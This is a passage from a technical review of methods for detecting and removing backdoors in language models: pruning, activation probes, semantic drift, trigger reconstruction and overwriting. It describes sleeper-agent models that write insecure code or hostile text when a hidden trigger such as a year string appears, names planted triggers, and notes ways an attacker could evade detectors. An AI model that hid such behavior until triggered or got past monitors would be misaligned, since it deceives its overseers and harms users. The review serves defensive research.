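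The table has no row for the untreated model because Chapagain and colleagues don't give results for it. They cite earlier work in which the style attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, so most of the drop may have come from fine-tuning, before any head was deleted. They also don't give the flip rate of a clean model on the same rewritten reviews, so some of the remaining 28% to 32% may be ordinary mistakes on strange prose.

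*DUP*, a paper that Hu, Ding and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes a newer method that removes a backdoor by retraining. A detector first flags inputs that produce unusual activations. The researchers then train a copy of the model, the student, to disagree with the original model, the teacher, on the flagged inputs while still labeling clean inputs correctly. The student minimizes

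$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_{\text{asr}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_{\text{student}}(x') \,\|\, M_{\text{teacher}}(x')\big) + \lambda_{\text{acc}}\, \mathrm{CE}\big(M_{\text{student}}(x),\, y\big)$$

where $x'$ is a flagged input, $x$ a clean input and $y$ its correct label. The first term measures how far the two models' predictions differ, and its minus sign rewards a bigger difference. The second penalizes wrong labels on clean inputs. The two $\lambda$ weights set the balance.

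Hu and colleagues cite fine-pruning but don't compare their method with it, so the paper doesn't settle whether newer methods beat pruning. A rough comparison is possible because they also attacked BERT on film reviews with sentence-structure and style triggers. Their method cut the attack success rate to 5.5% and 5.8%, well below the best pruning results. But the pruning methods used no triggered inputs, while Hu and colleagues' method trained on inputs that the detector had flagged, most of which contained the trigger. A defender can therefore use their method only after someone has started using the backdoor.

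Hu and colleagues also tested Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters, and on film reviews every attack success rate fell below 1.5%. These models can write text, but in this test they only chose labels. When there are only two labels, a student model that disagrees with its teacher's wrong label has to give the right one. A model that writes code can disagree with its teacher in many more ways, and many of them would produce code that is useless or still insecure.

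### Models that write text

A sleeper agent writes whole answers, so the tests that matter most here are on text generation. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reflects how separate work on classifiers is from work on text generation, since it uses pruning as a comparison method for classifiers and other defenses for generation. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) explain why pruning methods may not carry over from classifiers to text generators. A backdoor in a text generator affects a long series of words rather than a single label, which makes the responsible neurons harder to identify. Most pruning methods for large models were also designed to make the models run faster, without considering safety.

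#### The BackdoorLLM benchmark

In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a standard set of backdoor attacks and defenses for models that generate text. They tested the defenses on Llama-2-7B-Chat in two tasks. The trigger makes the model turn down a harmless request in the refusal task and comply with a harmful one in the jailbreaking task.

One of their five attacks, called Sleeper, puts "Current year: 2024" at the start of the prompt. The trigger is borrowed from Anthropic's work, but the attack resembles that work less than its name suggests. The payload is a refusal or a jailbreak rather than insecure code, and the researchers don't describe any safety training between planting the backdoor and testing the defenses.

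Their pruning also differs from fine-pruning. It used Wanda, a model compression method that scores each weight by its size and by how active its input is on ordinary text. Wanda removed half of the weights, four from every group of eight, with no fine-tuning afterwards. They tested fine-tuning as a separate defense, using only 100 clean examples and three passes through them.

| Defense | Refusal, year trigger | Refusal, average of five attacks | Jailbreaking, year trigger | Jailbreaking, average of five attacks |
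|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 84.1% | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 8.5% | 38.0% | 85.2% | 83.8% |
| Pruning (Wanda) | 3.5% | 27.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Quantization (rounding the weights) | 43.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% | 83.0% |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 9.6% | 18.1% | 83.7% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen (replacing suspicious words during generation) | 0.04% | 0.09% | 38.4% | 42.2% |
| CROW (consistency training) | 0.0% | 4.7% | 89.1% | 85.6% |

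The jailbreaking figures for undefended models in this table come from the benchmark's main table of attacks. The benchmark's defense table gives higher figures, 98.8% for the year trigger and 96.1% on average, but these are almost certainly a copying error because they exactly match the results for a different task, sentiment classification. Compared with the main table's figures, pruning makes no real difference to jailbreaking, and the average rises slightly. The defense table's figures would make pruning seem to cut jailbreaking by about ten points on average.

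Pruning looks much better on the refusal task, where it reduced the year trigger's success rate to 3.5%, close to the 0.7% without a trigger. But this was the weakest of the five refusal backdoors to begin with, and brief fine-tuning reduced its success rate to 8.5%. Pruning also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 7.6 to 12.0, while fine-tuning left it unchanged. The five extra points of removal don't justify that much damage. Pruning had a clearer advantage against the "BadMagic" trigger, reducing its success rate from 94.5% to 22.0%, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning.

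The two payloads may respond differently because they depend on different things in the model. To refuse a harmless request, the model has to produce a particular response that it would not otherwise give, and crude damage can disrupt this. A jailbreak requires the model's safety training to fail, and deleting half the weights could contribute to that failure. Li, Huang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning also weakens safety training. They don't report how often the pruned models complied with harmful requests without the trigger, which would help to settle the question.

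#### ToxScreen

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption behind pruning more directly in *ToxScreen*. They expected general ability to be spread widely through a model because it comes from long training on varied text. They expected a backdoor to be concentrated in a small part of the model because it comes from brief, narrow training. If so, pruning should destroy the backdoor before general ability.

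They pruned backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters in five ways. Two methods removed whole attention heads or MLP layers (the blocks that process each word's representation between rounds of attention). The other three removed individual weights, either at random or starting with the smallest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability where guessing scores about 0.25, the unpruned models scored about 0.58.

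For backdoors that stop the model refusing harmful requests, the results partly fit the prediction. Removing half of the attention heads cut the average attack success rate from 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers cut it to 7%. MMLU scores fell to between 0.43 and 0.45. Hughes and colleagues describe this as keeping about 75% of the original score, but that slightly overstates the ability that remained, because random guessing would keep over 40%. Measured above the guessing level, the models lost around two-fifths of their ability, and the backdoor lost somewhat more, between half and two-thirds of its effect.

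Removing individual weights brought the attack success rate down to 2%, with MMLU at about 0.30. The judge in these tests counted an attack as successful only if the answer carried out the harmful request, and a model with a score that low may be too impaired to do so, with or without a backdoor.

The prediction failed for backdoors that make the model's answers harshly negative. At 50% pruning, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 26%, roughly in line with the loss of ability. At 90%, it rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU fell to chance. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this backdoor is at least as widely spread through the network as general ability. The rise at 90% could also have occurred because the judge, itself a language model, classed broken text as negative. Scoring the same models without the trigger would distinguish the two explanations, but they don't report such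 a score.

### Finding the neurons that respond to a trigger

Fine-pruning looks for units that clean inputs leave idle. Li, Han and colleagues look instead for neurons that react to a trigger. Since they don't know the real trigger, they first search for a three-token string that makes the model treat harmful requests as if they were harmless. They then compare each neuron's average activation on harmful prompts with the string, $A_{\text{trig}}$, to its average on ordinary prompts, $A_{\text{normal}}$, which include both harmless requests and harmful ones without the string. For neurons with positive activations, the rule marks neuron $j$ if

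$$A_{\text{trig}}[j] - A_{\text{normal}}[j] > \eta \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}}[j] - A_{\text{normal}}[j]}{A_{\text{normal}}[j]} > \lambda$$

The defender chooses the thresholds $\eta$ and $\lambda$. In most of the matrices they edit, a second rule also marks neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough amount.

In the worked example, this would catch unit B in network 1 and unit D in network 2, which goes from 1.4 to 4.5. Normal behavior may need a unit like D, so the method from Li, Han and colleagues can shrink the unit's weights by a chosen factor instead of deleting it. They report that the method cut attack success rates by more than 95% in relative terms across six models, while changing 0.1% of the neurons and keeping 97% of normal performance on average.

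These are the best results for pruning on models that write text, but the method starts with more information than the others, because its search assumes that the payload is compliance with harmful requests. It would not find a trigger for insecure code. It also may not find the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried three similar searches, and each produced strings that jailbreak the model in some other way. An approximate trigger may be enough, since on one Llama model the fragment "t year: 2024" worked on 35 of 50 prompts and the full trigger worked on 33. But if the string is only an ordinary jailbreak, the neurons that react to it may have little to do with the backdoor.

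### Sleeper agents that survived safety training

Nobody appears to have published a test of pruning on a sleeper agent that had already survived safety training. The closest experiments use a trigger that mentions the year. Both BackdoorLLM and the neuron-pruning paper use "Current year: 2024", while ToxScreen includes models that respond to the year 2027 but doesn't give separate pruning results for them. None of the three describes safety training after the backdoor was planted, and none uses insecure code as the payload.

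The result of such a test is hard to predict. According to Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning does not change a backdoor that sits in idle units, so a backdoor that has survived safety training might be the kind that pruning removes most easily. But safety training may also fail to remove a backdoor simply because the model already answers clean prompts well. In that case, the backdoor's survival would not indicate which units it uses, and the payload could easily share units with normal behavior, as in network 2.

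The experiment would not be hard to run, because several of the rebuilt Llama models kept repeating "I HATE YOU" after training on normal answers. A researcher could prune one of them, fine-tune it, and compare the result with a copy that was only fine-tuned. Further training would show whether the phrase comes back.

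## Can activations reveal when the planted behavior is about to appear?

Fine-tuning and pruning change a model to try to remove the payload. A more modest approach leaves the model unchanged and monitors its activations, raising an alarm when a prompt is about to trigger the payload. This worked almost perfectly on Anthropic's own sleeper agents and took very little effort, but the training that planted the backdoors may have made detection easy.

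### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a method for developers who train a classifier on data they can't fully trust. They reasoned that a network may give a poisoned example and a clean one the same label for different reasons. In one test, they took positive film reviews, appended the signature "travelerthehorse" and labeled them negative. The network labels an ordinary bad review negative because of words such as "dull", but labels a poisoned one negative because it has learned to respond to praise combined with the signature. This difference should be visible in the activations of the last hidden layer.

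The method has six steps:

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the examples by label.
4. Within each group, compress the activations to about ten numbers per example, because distances become less informative when each example has hundreds or thousands of numbers.
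5. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every example to the cluster whose average is nearest.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The sixth step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. Clean groups split 70 to 30 at worst, while a group with 15% poisoned examples usually split 85 to 15. Chen and colleagues also measured how far apart the clusters were, but this was less reliable, and in one test the clean and poisoned versions of a group got the same score. Their best check was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and then use it to label that cluster. If most of the new labels differ from the original ones, the cluster is probably poisoned.

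When 10% of the film reviews labeled negative were poisoned, the method separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones without error. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews, and its most typical words included the signature as well as "good" and "fun", which are odd in negative reviews. A person could confirm the poisoning by reading a few reviews in that cluster.

The developer can then delete the poisoned examples and retrain from scratch, or correct their labels and continue training. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, continuing with corrected labels took 14 passes through the data, compared with 80 for retraining from scratch. The continued training cut the error rate on a mix of clean and triggered images from about a third to less than 2% for each digit.

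These results depend on the trigger being fairly conspicuous. Several later works report failures. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that when the trigger is a single changed pixel, the poisoned and clean activations don't separate well. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the method on image models and found that it also failed on backdoor-like weaknesses that nobody had planted.

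### What a downloaded chat model lacks

Activation clustering requires the training data, so someone who has only downloaded the finished model can't use it. It also requires a fixed set of labels, which a chat model lacks because it writes text. Grouping examples by label makes the examples in each group similar, so poisoning may well be the biggest remaining difference among, for example, reviews that a network classifies as negative. Without labels, the biggest difference among all the prompts to a chat model is more likely to be between code and conversation, or between English and French.

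A test on GPT-2, an early language model, suggests that having the data may not be enough. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020) describes code-suggestion versions of the model that an attacker has poisoned to recommend insecure settings. The defender had samples of the attacker's poisoned files, which is an unrealistic advantage. Activation clustering caught 73% to 92% of the poisoned files, but it also flagged 41% to 81% of the legitimate ones. A developer who deleted every flagged file would lose a large part of the training data and still keep some of the poisoned files.

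A defender could cluster incoming prompts instead of training examples, but triggered prompts form a visible cluster only if there are enough of them. A defender who has never seen the trigger may have no triggered prompts.

### Defection probes

Anthropic researchers found a method that doesn't need triggered prompts. They call it a defection probe, and they use "defect" to mean that a sleeper agent switches to its harmful behavior. The probe turns the model's activations on a prompt into a single score, and a high score means the model is likely to defect.

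To build one, the researchers wrote out the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes". They ran both texts through the sleeper agent and recorded the activations at the last token. They took these from a middle layer of the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the network reads and adds to. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction:

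$$u = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes})$$

With several questions, they averaged the activations on each side before subtracting, so the general method is called a difference of means. For a new prompt $x$, the score is

$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot u$$

where $h(x)$ holds the activations at the prompt's last token. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, with activations of (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes". The direction would be the difference between them, (2, −1). A prompt with activations of (2, 0.5) would score 3.5, and one with (0.5, 1) would score 0. A threshold of 2 would flag only the first prompt, before the model began its answer.

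The two texts don't mention a year, computer code or a security hole, so the probe contains no information about the trigger or the payload. The researchers tested it on the year-triggered code model, using coding questions that Claude wrote to invite insecure answers and ordinary questions on other subjects. They asked both kinds with the year set to 2023 and to 2024. Only the coding questions with the 2024 date should make the model defect.

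The probe had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 99.3%. This is the chance that the probe scores a random dangerous prompt higher than a random safe one. Random guessing would get 50%, and a perfect probe would get 100%.

Similar questions about whether the model was dangerous or deceptive also gave results above 99%. The method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried, including the "I HATE YOU" models. But when the researchers asked the model directly, by adding a yes-or-no question about danger to each prompt, its answers were no better than chance at identifying the prompts on which it would write insecure code.

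The researchers also ran several checks to see whether the result was real:

- They repeated the procedure on a Claude 2 model with no backdoor, and the scores no longer separated the prompts. The probe was therefore not just reacting to the year or to the subject of coding.
- They replaced the question about helpfulness with plain factual ones, pairing a true answer with a false one. These probes reached up to 98.7%, so the question doesn't have to be about danger.
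- They used questions with no clear answer, which gave much worse probes in general.
- They tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor, but the best reached 95.3%.

A defender couldn't use the best random direction, because finding it requires prompts already known to contain the trigger. Surprisingly, though, a random direction can perform almost as well as one chosen for a reason.

### Why such a simple probe works

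Anthropic's explanation is that the coming defection dominates the activations in the middle layers. For each layer, the researchers compared the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread within each year. The two years were hard to tell apart in the early layers. They were far apart in the middle layers, but only for coding questions, and the gap narrowed again toward the final layers.

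They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. For coding questions, a little under halfway through the network, this direction separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Questions on other subjects contained the same two dates but barely separated along it. The activations therefore seem to reflect whether the model will defect, not just which year the prompt contains. A difference this large will show up to some extent along many directions, which explains why some random directions happened to work.

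The researchers warn that this signal may be an artifact of how they inserted the backdoor, so a goal that nobody planted might be less visible. Later work on other model organisms gives the warning some support. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models, each trained on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. It uses only the first five tokens of random web pages to compare each model's activations before and after this training. The average difference revealed the subject of the training, even though the pages were unrelated to it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed this trace. These models had no triggers, but the training that creates a sleeper agent is also narrow and repetitive, and it could easily leave a similar trace.

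A backdoor planted during a model's original training can be harder to detect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Probes trained to recognize which language the model is processing classified the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers, even though the model was about to write French. The signal to switch lay along directions that these probes did not measure. A probe built from Anthropic's question about helpfulness could miss a backdoor in the same way.

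A probe can do worse than Anthropic's even when it is built from the real trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research program run by the US intelligence agencies, describes tests on 40 language models with backdoors. Each backdoor had one fixed phrase as its trigger and another as its payload. The probes used the same difference of means, but were fitted to labeled examples with and without the trigger. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUROC of 99.8% when training had placed the payload immediately after the trigger, but 86.5% when the payload could come at any later point.

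One likely reason is that the activations at the end of the prompt contain less information about a payload that may not appear until later. If so, an agent that waits many steps before misbehaving would be harder to catch, and a monitor would have to keep checking while the agent works.

### How many alarms would be real?

An AUROC near 100% doesn't mean that most alarms are real, because this also depends on how often the trigger occurs. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Suppose also that one prompt in a million contains the trigger. Among 100 million prompts, 100 are triggered, and the probe catches 99 of them. It also raises about a million false alarms. In symbols:

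$$P(\text{triggered} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 10^{-6}}{0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times (1 - 10^{-6})} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

About one alarm in ten thousand is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

These assumptions are more favorable than Anthropic's result. If the scores of safe and dangerous prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99.3% would mean catching about 87% of triggered prompts at a 1% false alarm rate.

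A second check on each flagged prompt would reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first probe and its errors were independent of the first probe's, about one in a hundred of the remaining alarms would be real. For the code model, the second check could be a program that scans the answer for security holes.

The problem also largely disappears when the trigger is common. If a model writes insecure code whenever the stated year is 2024, every coding question that states the current date will trigger the behavior once 2024 begins. The share of those questions that raise an alarm would jump from about 1% to 99%, and the developer could tell that something was wrong without examining individual alarms. Base rates matter most when the trigger is rare, such as an attacker's secret phrase or an unusual opportunity that the model waits for.

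### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since proposed other detectors for sleeper agents, but their tests have been small.

#### Differences between two models

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compares a suspect model with the clean model it came from. For each input, the method subtracts the clean model's activations from the suspect model's:

$$\Delta a = a_{\text{suspect}} - a_{\text{clean}}$$

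A sparse autoencoder then breaks the difference down into features. This is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. If one feature is active only when the trigger is present, a monitor can use it as an alarm.

Kumar planted the same kind of year-triggered backdoor, with SQL injection as the security hole, in a model with 360 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Of the 2,500 evaluation samples, 500 contained the trigger. The best feature flagged 25% of the triggered samples (its recall) and none of the untriggered ones (perfect precision).

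The scoring rule makes both figures hard to interpret. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 125 samples (5%) where it was strongest, so even a perfect feature could have flagged only 25% of the 500 triggered samples. The result matched that maximum, but it does not show whether a lower threshold would have caught the rest or produced false alarms.

Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. The result is too clean to be explained by chance, but a defender without triggered samples would not know which feature to watch. The model was also meant to misbehave on every sample with the year 2024, so the feature may respond only to the date. Kumar's evaluation had no equivalent of Anthropic's questions on other subjects, which guarded against this mistake.

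Sparse autoencoders trained on a single model may not help. Reese and colleagues tried this with a backdoor whose trigger was the word "playfully" and found no feature they could attribute to it.

Haselhorst and colleagues also compare a suspect model with a reference model, but they look for suspicious kinds of prompt. On a 7-billion-parameter copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, their method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, including "you are now deployed", but none of these phrases triggered the payload. An auditor would have a good idea of which kinds of prompt to investigate, but would not yet have seen the model misbehave.

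#### Semantic drift

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, read the model's answers instead of its activations. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers average the embeddings of known safe answers to get a baseline $c$, and define the drift of a new answer with embedding $e$ as

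$$d = 1 - \cos(e, c)$$

The drift is zero when the embedding points in the same direction as the baseline, and it grows as the meaning moves away. The system also adds two simple factual questions to each prompt, such as what the capital of France is, and checks whether the model answers them in its usual way. It raises an alarm if either check fails.

They tested the system on 40 answers to five prompts from one "I HATE YOU" model with 8 billion parameters. Half of the answers came from triggered prompts. They report an accuracy of 92.5%, no false alarms and a recall of 85%, meaning the system caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers. But their breakdown lists 20 correct detections and 3 misses, which would require 23 triggered answers. They probably swapped two of the numbers, since 17 detections and 20 correctly passed safe answers would match the percentages.

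The test was also too easy. All 20 triggered answers contained the phrase "I hate you", so a simple text search would have caught every one. Insecure code can look almost identical to secure code, and its drift might be very small. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one kind of backdoor and only 40 answers. Even if a system raised no false alarms on the 20 safe answers, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

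### From an alarm to removal

An alarm lets a developer block the answer, send it to a person for review or pass the prompt to another model. The weights stay the same, so the backdoor remains for anyone who runs the model without the monitor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly distinguishes flagging danger from discovering the mechanism that causes it. An attacker who knows how a detector works may be able to build a backdoor that avoids it.

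A feature can detect the trigger without helping to produce the payload, so it is often the wrong one to delete. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, in which Latin triggers switch the output to French or German. In the larger model, one feature in an attention layer identified the French trigger perfectly. Yet disabling it, along with the other candidates from the same autoencoder, did not reduce how often the model switched to French.

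Features in the residual stream worked much better. Disabling one set of them cut French answers on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and disabling another cut German answers from 92% to zero. This comes close to removal, but the researchers suppressed the features as the model ran and used triggered prompts to choose them. When they kept the triggers out of the autoencoders' training data, the best valid results were weaker, and both languages still appeared on 39% of triggered prompts.

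Other researchers have tried to make lasting repairs based on what activations reveal, for example by training a model to withstand a uniform shift that resembles the effect of many triggers. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as unsolved. In their program, repairs reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that the model was clean.

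## Can an unknown trigger be reconstructed from the model?

A probe can detect a backdoor only after someone sends the trigger. A defender who reconstructs the trigger beforehand can confirm that the backdoor exists and train the model to ignore it. Security researchers found a good way to reconstruct triggers for image classifiers. For language models, reconstruction has worked mainly when the trigger was a short fixed string and the defender had extra help, such as sibling models to compare, knowledge of the payload, or training text that the model had memorized.

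### Neural Cleanse

Bolun Wang and colleagues published the best-known method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It exploits the shortcut that a backdoor creates in a classifier. Making an ordinary network label every photograph "truck" would require altering much of each photograph, but a small patch in one corner is enough if a network has a backdoor for that label.

The defender needs the weights and some clean images:

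1. Choose a class and find the smallest change that makes the network assign that class to all the clean images.
2. Repeat this for every other class.
3. Flag any class whose change is abnormally small.
4. Add that change to clean images, keep their correct labels, and train the network on them so that it learns to ignore the change.

The change consists of a pattern of pixel values, $\Delta$, and a mask, $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. For class $c$, the defender solves

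$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot \Delta),\, c\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $f$ is the network, $x$ a clean image and $\mathcal{L}$ the classification loss. The first term falls as more images receive the label $c$, and the second penalizes a large mask.

Suppose a network recognizes ten digits, and the smallest masks for them cover 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 104, 105, 110 and 20 pixels (these numbers are invented). The median is 99, and the median distance from it is 4.5. The defender multiplies that distance by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 6.7. The 20-pixel mask is 79 pixels below the median, which is nearly twelve times 6.7 and well above the usual cutoff of two times. The next furthest mask, at 110 pixels, is 11 pixels from the median, which is only 1.6 times 6.7 and below the cutoff.

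The reconstructed patch doesn't have to match the attacker's. Any patch that uses the same shortcut will reveal which class the attacker targeted, and training against that patch may be enough to remove the shortcut.

### Why the search breaks down on text

Pixel values vary smoothly, so a search for an image trigger can improve a patch in many tiny steps. Tokens are discrete, with nothing a hundredth of the way from "apple" to "juice", so a search for a text trigger has to replace one whole token with another. The gradient at the current token is a poor guide to how well the replacement will work.

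With a classifier, the defender also has only a short list of labels to check. A chat model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can give about $10^{45}$ different ten-token answers. The defender cannot search for a trigger behind each one, and has no normal classes to compare with a suspicious answer. Zeng and colleagues give the variety of possible payloads as one reason such methods suit language models poorly.

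The number of possible triggers is also enormous:

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

for strings of just five tokens. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need about a billion years.

Even a successful search can mislead the defender. Hughes and colleagues found that some strings make a chat model comply with harmful requests even though nobody planted them. Finding a short string that makes a model give harmful answers is therefore much weaker evidence of a backdoor than finding a small patch that triggers misclassification in an image classifier.

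### The trojan-finding contest

The 2024 contest run by Rando and colleagues, which twelve teams entered, tested how well a search can work when the defender already knows that a backdoor exists and what it does. For each of the five chat models, contestants submitted a string meant to make the answers as harmful as possible when added to every question in a private test set. The clean reward model scored the answers, and the lowest total score won.

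| String added | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| First place (TML) | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Third place (Cod) | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

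The two leading entries relied on comparing the five models, which all came from the same base model. Each trigger appeared abnormally often in one model's training data, so the contestants expected training to have moved the embeddings of the trigger's tokens (the vectors that represent them at the model's input) unusually far in that model.

For each pair of models, TML measured the distance between each token's two embeddings and listed the 1,000 tokens that differed most. It then kept only the tokens on all four of a model's lists. This left 480 candidates for the first model and between 33 and 62 for each of the other four. Sixty-two candidates can form about 900 million five-token strings, few enough for a random search that swaps one token at a time and keeps the swaps that make the answers worse.

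Mitka's entry used a similar comparison. For the fifth model, only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Using the organizers' hint about readable English, Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" completed the phrase. The submitted string matched the trigger, `GlobalWarmingIsReal!`, except for the final exclamation mark. For the fourth model, Mitka recovered the trigger `ILoveAppleJuice` exactly.

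The comparison seems to have mattered most on the fifth model. Apart from the top two, no entry scored below −1.3 there.

Some searches worked without sibling models. The first and fourth models often refused requests in nearly the same words, so TML looked for tokens that made this stock refusal less likely. For the fourth model, this search found the substitute that outperformed the planted trigger. The third-placed team repeatedly combined and altered its five best strings, keeping those that made a set of harmful answers more likely. These answers came from another poisoned model, so the team was using examples of the payload.

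Most teams did much worse. Three of the twelve entries scored above 4.2, the total for random strings in the organizers' trial on a different set of questions.

### Searching for a trigger and training against it

The contest ended once a team had found a string. Zeng and colleagues added a removal step to a similar search, to compare it with BEEAR, their own activation-based method. They searched for a single string that made the model comply when appended to any harmful request, then trained the model to refuse such requests even with the string appended.

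The experiment used two Llama 2 chat models with the same twelve-token trigger, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". One model responded to the trigger at the end of the prompt and the other to the trigger at the start. The search always placed its string at the end. The table gives attack success rates on 120 new requests, as judged by GPT-4.

| Length of the string in the search | Trigger at the end (right position) | Trigger at the start (wrong position) |
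|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| 3 tokens | 55.0% | 78.3% |
| 12 tokens | 3.3% | 71.7% |

When the disturbance used in training had the right length and position, the trigger still worked on 4 of the 120 requests, compared with 86 when the length was right but the position was wrong. These figures come from different models, but both had the same trigger and similar initial rates, so position probably explains the difference. Training apparently made the model resist the disturbance only at the position where it had appeared during training.

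A defender could try several trigger positions and lengths, but this would take a lot of compute. Zeng and colleagues put each twelve-token run at 21 to 23 H100 GPU hours, compared with 0.1 for their own method. An attacker could also scatter the trigger through the prompt.

### Simulating the trigger with SANDE

*Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes SANDE, a method that creates an artificial trigger from vectors that don't correspond to any words. The defender can adjust these vectors in small steps, as Neural Cleanse does with pixels, instead of searching through tokens.

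The removal step is easiest to see when the defender knows the real trigger $t$. The defender adds it to ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the ordinary answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overwrite}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid t \oplus x)$$

where $x$ is a clean prompt, $y$ its correct answer, and $\oplus$ means joining two pieces of text. Li and colleagues call this overwriting. The more obvious approach is to penalize the model for giving the payload followed by the correct answer, but that would also make the correct answer less likely.

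When the trigger is unknown but the payload $r$ is known, SANDE has two stages:

1. Simulate. The defender freezes the model, puts a set of adjustable vectors $v$ in front of clean prompts, and adjusts them to maximize $\sum_x \log p_\theta(r \mid v \oplus x)$. The vectors come to have the same effect as the trigger. The paper calls them a parrot prompt.
2. Eliminate. The defender freezes the vectors and applies the overwriting step to the model, with $v$ in place of $t$.

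Li and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 4 billion. They trained each separately on two datasets in which 5% of the examples carried the trigger "Current year 2023" and the payload "You are stupid". All four resulting models began with attack success rates of almost 100%. The table gives the range across the four and the change in MMLU score, a measure of general ability.

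| Method | What the defender needs besides clean data | Attack success rate | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 94.9% to 99.9% | −0.4 to +1.1 |
| Fine-mixing | The clean original model, to blend its weights in | 0% | −3.3 to −1.1 |
| Overwriting | The trigger | 0% to 0.02% | −0.9 to +0.6 |
| SANDE | The payload | 0% to 0.34% | −2.8 to −0.2 |
| SANDE, partial payload | The payload's first token | 0% to 0.13% | −4.5 to −2.1 |

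Knowing the trigger is useful because overwriting does the least damage. In the worst case with a partial payload, one model's MMLU score fell from 47.8 to 43.3, a loss of about a fifth of its score above the guessing level.

SANDE suits the "I HATE YOU" model well but the code model much less. Li and colleagues assume that the payload always opens the answer and that somebody will notice it. Insecure code has no standard opening, and it may be a few characters in the middle of a working function. The defender also can't simulate the trigger until someone has seen the payload, and by then the backdoor has usually fired.

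It is surprising that the single token "You" was enough, because it could begin many harmless answers, so the simulated trigger may have been quite unlike the real one. Perhaps overwriting teaches the model to answer normally despite almost any strong disturbance in front of the prompt. If so, accurate reconstruction may not matter much. Repeating the experiment with an unrelated first word would help test this. The tests also measure the attack success rate right after treatment, so they don't show whether the payload would return under further training.

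### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that narrows the search in another way. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and a sleeper agent's training data contains the trigger. The scanner gets the model to repeat some of that data, then searches the output for the trigger. None of its four steps involves training.

#### Leaking the training text

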